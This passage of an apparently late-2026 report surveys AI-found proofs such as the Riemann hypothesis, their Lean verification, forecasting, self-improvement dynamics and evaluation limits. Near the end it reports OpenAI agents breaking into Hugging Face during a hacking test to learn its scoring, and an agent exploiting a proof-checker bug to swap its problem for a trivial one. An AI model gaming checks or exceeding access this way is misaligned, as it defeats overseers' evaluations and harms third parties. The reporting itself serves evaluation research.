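2. A zero with real part above ½ would push the total over this ceiling somewhere in one of the stretches, so no such zero exists.
3. Because the zeros are symmetric, there are none with real part below ½ either.

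The first step is the hard one. It builds on a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov counted points by constructing a function with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at every point, there are at most 100 points. Repeated zeros show up in a function's derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

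Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, each replacing one repetition. If X is a trillion, the chain has a million lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

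### What Alpöge contributed

The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and started from a result that OpenAI's AI had produced and the company had announced on 6 October. Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since his student days. He says he saw that two ideas from a much simpler setting could be combined, and that he steered the work to the right analogous setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He has little mastery of some of the theory used in the finished argument.

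Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. That is the most natural reading of Alpöge's account, though nobody has rerun the work without him. After six weeks of joint work, it is also unclear which of his suggestions were necessary. OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, because a person who types a single prompt contributes little beyond choosing the problem.

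A human competitor, Alessandro Masullo, had written a 940-page draft proof without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford made it public hours after Alpöge's announcement. Readers using AI models reported problems in it the same day, and Masullo says it is far from ready.

### How mathematicians know the proof is correct

Checking a proof of this importance usually takes months, but this one took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the files was exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one with the same name. Several independent checkers, written in different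 programming languages, then accepted the proof.

The checkers themselves could still have a bug. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unprompted, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's files.

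Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, independently compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A separate checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and deserved attention only because of the Lean files. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from the main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove. A shortened Lean proof appeared on 25 November. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation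 of the hypothesis that still leaves out the decisive arithmetic bound. So within two weeks people could explain the easier steps well, but most of the difficulty remained.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so on their definition Alpöge and Claude have not produced one. The definition fits much of what mathematicians want from proofs. But an argument can be valid without anybody understanding it, so failing to meet the definition isn't evidence that the machine can't reason. The definition also points to a practical difficulty with reasoning beyond the human level. People can trust an argument they don't understand if a reliable checker accepts it, but few such checkers exist outside mathematics and some kinds of programming.

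### Known tools or a new idea?

Most of the proof appears to be known mathematics. Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results behind it, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, tried to measure this breadth with Claude's help in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He sorted the Lean files of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and counted how often a step in one field used a step from another. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to 12 fields, and the highest share of links between steps that crossed fields, at 29%. The human proofs in the comparison, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, drew less widely.

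These figures are rough, because Zador's software assigned each file to a field based on its name and the names of the results inside. Breadth is also a poor measure of originality. Alpöge's files depend on nothing outside Mathlib, so they also contain any theory they need that Mathlib lacks. Some of the breadth is therefore background that a human author would have cited.

The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had connected. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. The chain of √X theta lifts is a good candidate for the new connection. Every link in the chain is a known construction, but specialists apparently hadn't thought of using one a million times over to imitate a derivative. It is fair to call this "recombination"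 if the term also covers much of the best human mathematics. The proof doesn't settle the harder question of whether AI can form wholly new concepts.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture fits the same description. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist quoted in Quanta Magazine, pointed out that the model had relied on difficult mathematics that people had already worked out, though he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

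Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which searched the tree of possible moves much further than a person could. This undersells Claude, because a proof can continue in far more ways at each step than a chess game can, and even a very fast search would get nowhere without a good sense of which continuations are promising. Alpöge also describes analogies that suggested where to look, which sounds closer to AlphaGo's mixture of intuition and calculation. Yates thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37".

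### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions in Lean.

The problem is about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. Every square table of numbers has a determinant and a permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one term for every way of picking one number from each row so that no two share a column. The determinant subtracts half of these terms, while the permanent adds them all.

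The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Because of them, subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change the determinant. One can repeat this until most of the table is zero, and nothing similar works for the permanent.

| Size of table | Number of terms | Multiplications for the determinant, roughly | Operations for the permanent by a well-known fast method, roughly |
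|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| 10 × 10 | 3.6 million | 330 | 10,000 |
| 20 × 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2,700 | 21 million |
| 30 × 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 9,000 | 32 billion |

The third column grows like the cube of the table's size, and the last column slightly more than doubles each time the table gains a row and a column. Computer scientists had long believed that no method could compute the permanent with only polynomial growth, meaning growth like some fixed power of the size, but they had not been able to prove it. The new theorem proves it for methods that use only additions and multiplications of ordinary numbers.

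VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, but does not imply it. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

It is too early to say how original the ideas are. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether its ideas have been used before. Specialists have to read the proofs to judge that, and by early December they had had less than two weeks. Two companies had proofs on the same day, which suggests that the problem was within reach of this generation of models and that solving it didn't depend on one lucky run.

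### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can factor large numbers exponentially faster than any known method for ordinary computers, because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern that they can detect. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a speed-up this large requires some structure of this kind. More exactly, they conjectured that a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs.

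The conjecture is about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads the data T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the data. According to the conjecture, if this probability varies appreciably from one input to another, at least one bit must have an appreciable influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, put its value into the polynomial, work out which of the remaining bits matters most, and read that one next. Each read removes some of the variation. After a manageable number of reads, the unread bits hardly matter on most inputs, and the computer can give the answer that is more likely on average.

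The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean has certified this proof too, and Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through it and understood it, so a proof found by AI can be readable. They understood it within weeks, which suggests that it stays fairly close to concepts they already had, though a new idea can also be short and easy to follow.

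### Old ciphers and future events

In the autumn of 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of coded letters that historians and hobbyists had listed as unsolved. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains a list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had solved most of them since mid-September.

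Like a proof, the solution to a cipher is hard to find but easy to recognise, because a wrong key almost always produces nonsense. Finding it takes knowledge of old languages and spelling habits, and patience with many failed attempts. The results are weaker evidence of reasoning beyond the best people than the proofs are, because skilled codebreakers had probably given some of these letters little attention, whereas generations of number theorists had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

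Forecasting is further from mathematics, because the evidence is incomplete and even a perfect argument can lead to the wrong answer. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that in September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Winning a contest with many entrants depends partly on luck, so a comparison of teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The bots have caught up with very good human forecasters but have not clearly passed them.

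Hardly any forecasters, human or AI, expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In July the community forecast on Metaculus was for a proof in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement it was still 2035. In October Tao suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions, put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. Claude did worse. When asked how likely a proof was within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later recognised that its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking.

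### Long tasks, and where models still fall short

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks that took from seconds to many hours, and then had models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to this decline. A simple curve of that kind is

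p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time that a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply the chance falls. The number h is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Half is not a standard that anyone would accept from an employee. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of ten hours reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of up to two and a half hours.

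In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached six or seven hours by December 2026. Progress was probably faster, since models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents supervised by an engineer have also done far larger jobs, such as converting Bun. That job suits a machine because the old program shows what the new one should do.

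A software project's maintainer may reject code that works, because they also look at whether a change is readable, fits the rest of the project and avoids later problems. Tests catch little of this. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a maintainer would accept a model's change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The models that Hong tried on Epoch AI's own work similarly fell short of what Epoch expects from its staff.

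Language models have also been weak in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a player into small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the leading models scored below 1%. Models change quickly, so those scores are weak evidence about the models of December. But the abilities of language models can be very uneven, since one disproved the unit distance conjecture in mathematics only two months after the test came out.

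### Do the models only appear to reason?

Some critics regard the written reasoning of language models as an imitation of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, became the best-known case for this view. The team gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles and failed completely past a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help much.

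Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named Claude Opus as an author. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could only fail them. The larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, since a puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. An answer counted as correct only if every move was right.

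| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake at 99.9% accuracy per move | At 99.99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0 | 4% |

A model's accuracy can therefore collapse even if it handles every move equally well. This arithmetic doesn't explain everything in the Apple study, such as the shrinking effort, and being unable to carry out a given procedure is a weakness. But people have it too, and few would get through 32,767 moves on paper. They would write a program, which a language model can also do.

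The proofs of 2026 make the general objection hard to maintain. Text that merely resembles a proof fails in Lean at the first invalid step, and the checkers accepted 17 million lines. If reasoning means getting from premises to a conclusion by valid steps, these systems reason. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post included in Torres' digest, Aaronson made fun of the older view.

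However, the system included Lean. A model that can submit a step, read the error message and try again needs much less accuracy than one that has to be right the first time, and the puzzles in the Apple study allowed no such corrections. Much of what looks like the model's reasoning in these proofs may be repeated attempts combined with Lean's reliable checking. This hardly disqualifies the result, since mathematicians also rely on paper, colleagues and referees. It matters more for legal arguments and diagnoses, which have no equivalent automatic check.

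### How far the ability carries

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks sceptics can no longer say, as they could until November, that AI is solving whichever famous problems happen to suit it. His reason is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including developing better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is less than a weapon needs but comes from a process that could continue.

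Williams takes this seriously but also considers the opposite possibility, that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The results of 2026 fit both views better than one might expect, because Yudkowsky's prediction covers only what can be tested. Proofs can be checked in Lean, cipher solutions by whether they produce readable text, and forecasts by what happens. AI has matched or passed the best people in each of these areas. When software maintainers or employers judge the work, the best models still fail about half the time or fall below the standard for staff. This pattern would follow if verifiable rewards drive most of the progress, though a few tests are not enough to establish it.

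The case that AI is superhuman at proving theorems stated by other people is now strong. No one had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, and AI solved several other long-open problems in the same month. Alpöge's help is a reason for caution about this proof, but much less of one about OpenAI's hundreds of single-prompt results. Mathematicians also decide which problems are worth stating and build theories that others use for decades, and none of these results tests whether a model can do those things better than mathematicians.

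General superintelligence requires outperforming humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, so proving theorems is not enough to establish it. AI systems are usually stronger in mathematics than in other fields, but AI research may be an exception because so much of it consists of programming, mathematics and experiments with measurable results. A system that was superhuman only at this kind of work could still speed up the development of more general systems. The size of the speed-up would depend on the rest of the research, such as deciding which experiments deserve months of computing time, where results are slow and nobody can compute the right answer.

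## Whether learning could leave human thinking behind

An AI that was superhuman at AI research might build successors with ideas that no person has had. The proofs of 2026 make this easier to imagine, but they answered questions people had asked, mostly using concepts people had already defined. To leave human thinking behind, a system would have to form new concepts itself, and how quickly it did so would depend on more than how fast it thinks.

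### The abstraction barrier

Some researchers suspect that today's models can't form new basic concepts. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind formulated this hypothesis, called the abstraction barrier, and Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, list it among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence. People developed the concept of force by watching things move, feeling them push back, and slowly working out which parts of the experience to name, whereas a language model receives the concept ready-made as a word. On this view, a model can recombine such concepts with superhuman speed and memory but can't create new ones.

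Lerchner's underlying argument is about computation in general. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, summarises it as the "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of confusing a physical process with an abstract description of it. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, but OR if high means 0. Nothing physical about the circuit determines which description is correct. Lerchner concludes that symbols need an experiencing agent to connect them with the physical world, so computation alone can neither be conscious nor discover a new basic concept. Bishop notes that others, including the philosopher John Searle, had already made much of the case about consciousness.

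The weak step in Lerchner's argument is the one from consciousness to discovery. The circuit opens a valve at the same moment whatever anyone calls its output. Similarly, a category that a machine forms can improve its predictions whether or not it means anything to the machine, so Lerchner could be wrong about discovery even if the claim about consciousness is right.

Genewein and colleagues make a milder claim, about current models only. They say these models inherited the concepts of "force" and "causality" from people and lack a mechanism for discovering them from scratch. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that such a model, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

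They are probably right, but no person could have done it either. More than two centuries and the work of thousands of people lie between Newton and Einstein. Hassabis's test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1911 has to come up with general relativity, is fairer because it requires a single step.

### Models that know only the past

Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Researchers therefore have to train new models on old text.

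One of the largest is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). That is less than 2% of the text Meta used for Llama 3. The researchers tested whether such models, which have never read about digital computers, could learn to program from a few examples. With 100 tries at each problem, they solved far fewer than models of the same design trained on the web, though their results improved slightly with size. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small change to an example. In one case, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but it falls well short of forming a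 new concept.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something closer to Hassabis's test. He trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text written before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in Nature, describes the results. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But the model did not develop the idea, and it mostly failed, usually by imitating the style of old physics texts.

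Hla had also given the model the thought experiment about a closed lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. This is a large hint, because much of Einstein's achievement lay in seeing that the lift mattered. Panchekha, who has attempted a rediscovery test of his own, similarly argues that scientists of the time could not have written a prompt that would have led a language model to calculus, evolution or special relativity.

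Later knowledge also leaks in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, since a model's right answer about an event after the cut-off suggests that its training data mentioned the event. Even one footnote from 1920 could ruin a test on general relativity. Poor transcription is another problem. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on conventional software's transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Some automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

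The failures so far are therefore weak evidence for the abstraction barrier. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which could not do anything close to the mathematics that models do in 2026. If such a weak model discovered relativity, that would be strong evidence against the barrier, but we would expect it to fail even if there were no barrier.

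Tests on modern models avoid the shortage of text but have to hide what the model already knows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small trial in which a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation. One pair was dark energy and grey dust, two explanations of why distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected. The model was right 87% of the time over 60 trials with the real names, but only 48% of the time with the names disguised, which is no better than chance. The exception was Einstein against Lorentz, which it got right every time even in disguise, perhaps because it still recognised the case. With only five cases and one small model, the trial mainly shows that memory can easily be mistaken for judgement.

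*InquiTree* (2026) compares how research agents do on papers published before and after their training data ends, and finds that they falter on the later ones. It concludes that current models are powerful at retrieving and combining what is known, but not yet able to drive research at the frontier on their own. Since the study appeared in June 2026, however, AI has produced some mathematics that was not in any model's training data.

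### The jump to a new theory

Good predictions don't require a good theory. In a study that Keyon Vafa led with Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. When they looked for the law of gravity it had learned, they found a different wrong law for each group of systems. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that people move from good predictions to world models all the time, and that the researchers wanted to know whether AI had done so yet.

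Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, that people have to compress what they know into a few deep concepts because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. On his account, a machine that exchanges information quickly and has a large memory can keep a separate rule for every case, so it may never need a concept that covers them all.

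In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) thinks the missing ability is abduction, inventing a new hypothesis to explain the facts. He distinguishes it from induction, which draws a general rule from many cases, and deduction, which works out what follows from a rule. Language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but Zahavy considers them structurally incapable of the leap that Einstein described, from experience to new axioms. He wrote this in January 2026, and the proofs since then don't refute it, because he had already conceded that a model could prove theorems from premises someone else supplied.

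His main example is general relativity, for which there was very little data. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the discrepancy disappears if gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. A learner that simply picked the shortest description of the planets' orbits would probably have chosen Hall's adjusted exponent over Einstein's curved spacetime. Einstein started from a question that isn't in the orbital data, which was why gravity and acceleration feel the same.

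"Structurally incapable" is still too strong. Zahavy shows that compressing observations doesn't explain this discovery, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning does more than compress observations. According to 张, Mullainathan called the disproof of the unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. The disproof still built on ideas from the existing literature. If new concepts range from small to large, the disproof suggests that models can already form small ones, though nobody knows how large a concept they can form.

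### Inherited concepts, play and instruments

People inherit nearly all their concepts too. Einstein needed a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had invented sixty years earlier, and his friend Marcel Grossmann had to point him to it. Most scientists never add a basic concept to their field, so a machine that only recombined inherited ideas could still do what most researchers do. This reply defends the intelligence of today's models, but it doesn't show that they can invent basic concepts, as people did with force.

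AlphaZero is better evidence against the barrier. It learned chess without human games and formed concepts that grandmasters found unnatural but could partly learn, so a computer can form new concepts without an experiencing agent to supply them. But the board, pieces and rules of chess are already defined as symbols, whereas a physicist has to decide what counts as an object, a cause or a measurement error. The systems covered by Lerchner's hypothesis also learn mainly from human writing, which AlphaZero did not use. AlphaZero's success therefore refutes the strong claim about computation but not the weaker one about language models.

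AI could rely less on human writing by learning from instruments. In some research groups, AI already chooses and plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI forms new hypotheses from the results. The data from these experiments are not human writing, though people built the instruments and decided what they should record. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence may require this kind of learning, in which a system abstracts new concepts from raw sensor data and tests them by acting on the world. They add that a large collective of models could far exceed human groups even if no single model managed it.

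### Deutsch's standard

The physicist David Deutsch has a stricter idea of discovery than most people who test for it. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that science consists of explanations, that people create them by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that a good explanation is "hard to vary" while still accounting for the facts. Hall's law of gravity is easy to vary, because if Mercury's orbit had turned by 50 arcseconds a century, Hall could have changed a few digits. General relativity has no number to adjust in this way, so a different result would have refuted it.

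By this standard, a model that predicts every experiment correctly but can't explain why has not discovered anything. In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Altman asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Deutsch said he thought he would be convinced if a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity and could also explain which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on them. Altman accepted this as a test.

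Quantum gravity is a good test in one respect, because physicists have wanted a theory of it for decades and nobody can look the answer up. The request for a story is harder to defend, because a model can write a convincing account of motives that had no influence on its work, and an explanation that is hard to vary is good regardless of who produced it or why. Deutsch presumably wants the story to distinguish creating a theory from stumbling on one. A better check might be to give the model a related problem and see whether it can again choose a promising approach.

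Physicists might also be unable to tell whether the theory was true, because the effects of quantum gravity should be clearly visible only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle accelerator can reach.

### What a digital mind can do that a person cannot

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. Today's models can take in several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. More chips can make a model think faster, or let it follow more lines of thought at once. A running system can move to better hardware, and its owner can pause it, back it up and restore it.

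The ability to copy a trained system probably matters most. Training a surgeon or a physicist takes more than ten years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once a company has trained one artificial specialist, it can make a thousand more with the same skills and memories, provided it has enough chips to run them. Copies can also share directly what they learn. If a thousand copies practise on different problems, a training program can average the resulting changes to their parameters and give the average to all of them, as developers already do during training. People have to put a lesson into words, and much of it is lost when they do.

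These advantages make a system faster and broader but don't give it a new kind of thought. A thousand copies of it also share the same blind spots, as the Go programs did when they practised only against themselves.

### Ten times more effective computing a year

The number and size of the copies a company can run depend on its effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three trends from about the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies have spent 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms have needed a third of the computing to reach the same performance.

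1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 and call it conservative. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at 6 instead of 3. The result is very sensitive to such choices because the errors compound.

| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 | 180,000 | 32 billion |
| The same, with algorithms improving 6 times a year | 22.5 | 5.8 million | 33 trillion |
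| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 1,850 | 3.4 million |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 | 8 | 58 |

Growth in spending is the trend least likely to last. If spending multiplied by 2.5 every year for a decade, a company that spends $10 billion on computing this year would end up spending about 9,500 times as much, or $95 trillion, which is not far short of the world's annual output. The other two trends would matter a great deal even without it. Genewein and colleagues assume that computing costs fall at least fourfold each year. At that minimum rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only a few laboratories can now afford, such as the run behind the Navier-Stokes proof, would then be cheap, even if the best models stopped improving.

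None of this shows how much cleverer the best models would get. The figure for algorithms measures how much less computing a newer method needs to match an old result, which doesn't imply that better results are possible. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ten times the effective computing would bring ten times the ability or only a fixed improvement. In the second case, exponential growth in computing would produce steady, unspectacular progress.

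### AI that does AI research

Progress could speed up if AI improved the research that produces AI. Models already write most of the code at the leading laboratories, but writing code is only part of the work. If programming takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the other 60% takes as long as before and the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. The gain becomes large only when AI also chooses the experiments, interprets the results and does whatever else is left.

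People are poor judges of this gain. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The 19% is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with laboratories' impressions of their own speed-up. METR's time horizons don't measure this gain.

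Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what one would have to measure. His model borrows an idea from epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research, the corresponding number is

R = χa / σ

- a is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, if nothing gets in the way.
- χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of this gain that survives testing, training and everything else between an idea and the next model.
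- σ is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress, because the easier discoveries are gone.

Suppose each 1% improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, half of that gain survives, and further progress gets 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75, and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If the laboratory tests and adopts AI's ideas more efficiently, so that 80% of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2 and each improvement leads to a larger one, even if the models are no more capable than before.

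In the basic model, more chips or more staff speed up research but leave R unchanged. Fast progress therefore does not prove that AI is amplifying itself, and a laboratory could pass the threshold well before anyone noticed an acceleration. Several laboratories could also pass it together. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's, the combined figure is 1.1, although neither would pass the threshold alone.

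The time needed to develop a new model limits how fast the extra progress can grow. However much research a company does, that progress can't grow by more than a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, it can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones would lower this to about 2.1, and the 60 days that Amodei first called for would lower it to about 1.8.

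### Harder problems and slow experiments

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They think AI could expand the research workforce fast enough to make up for this. If effective computing grew tenfold each year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months, whereas the human research workforce took decades to grow that much.

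The comparison covers only thinking. AI researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments, so a laboratory that uses all its chips to run the researchers has none left for experiments. Training a large model also takes weeks or months, no matter how quickly the researchers came up with the idea.

Outside computing, the delays are longer. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first measured the predicted bending of starlight in 1919, when the Sun passed in front of a suitable group of stars during an eclipse. They didn't detect gravitational waves directly until 2015. An AI that found the theory in an afternoon would still have had to wait for the eclipse, unless it thought of a quicker test. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. They argue that if superintelligence depends on new concepts that only experiments can confirm, intelligence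 might grow at the pace of laboratory science rather than computing.

### Judging work above human level

Superhuman work is hard to judge, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Models soon get top marks on existing tests, experts can't grade answers they don't understand, and automatic scoring covers only the behaviour its designers expected.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Genewein and colleagues describe a milder case, in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap the problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some of the other agents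 objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers think these objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. AI might therefore help to judge AI, provided that the agents doing the judging don't cheat too.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two other approaches. AI systems could set problems for each other, which is quick but may test only a narrow range of skills. Or developers could use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success is hard to fake but feedback is slow and rare. Neither approach solves the problem yet. A theory of quantum gravity from GPT-8 would be difficult for both, since no other model would know the answer and no accelerator could check it.

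### A fast forecast and a sceptical model

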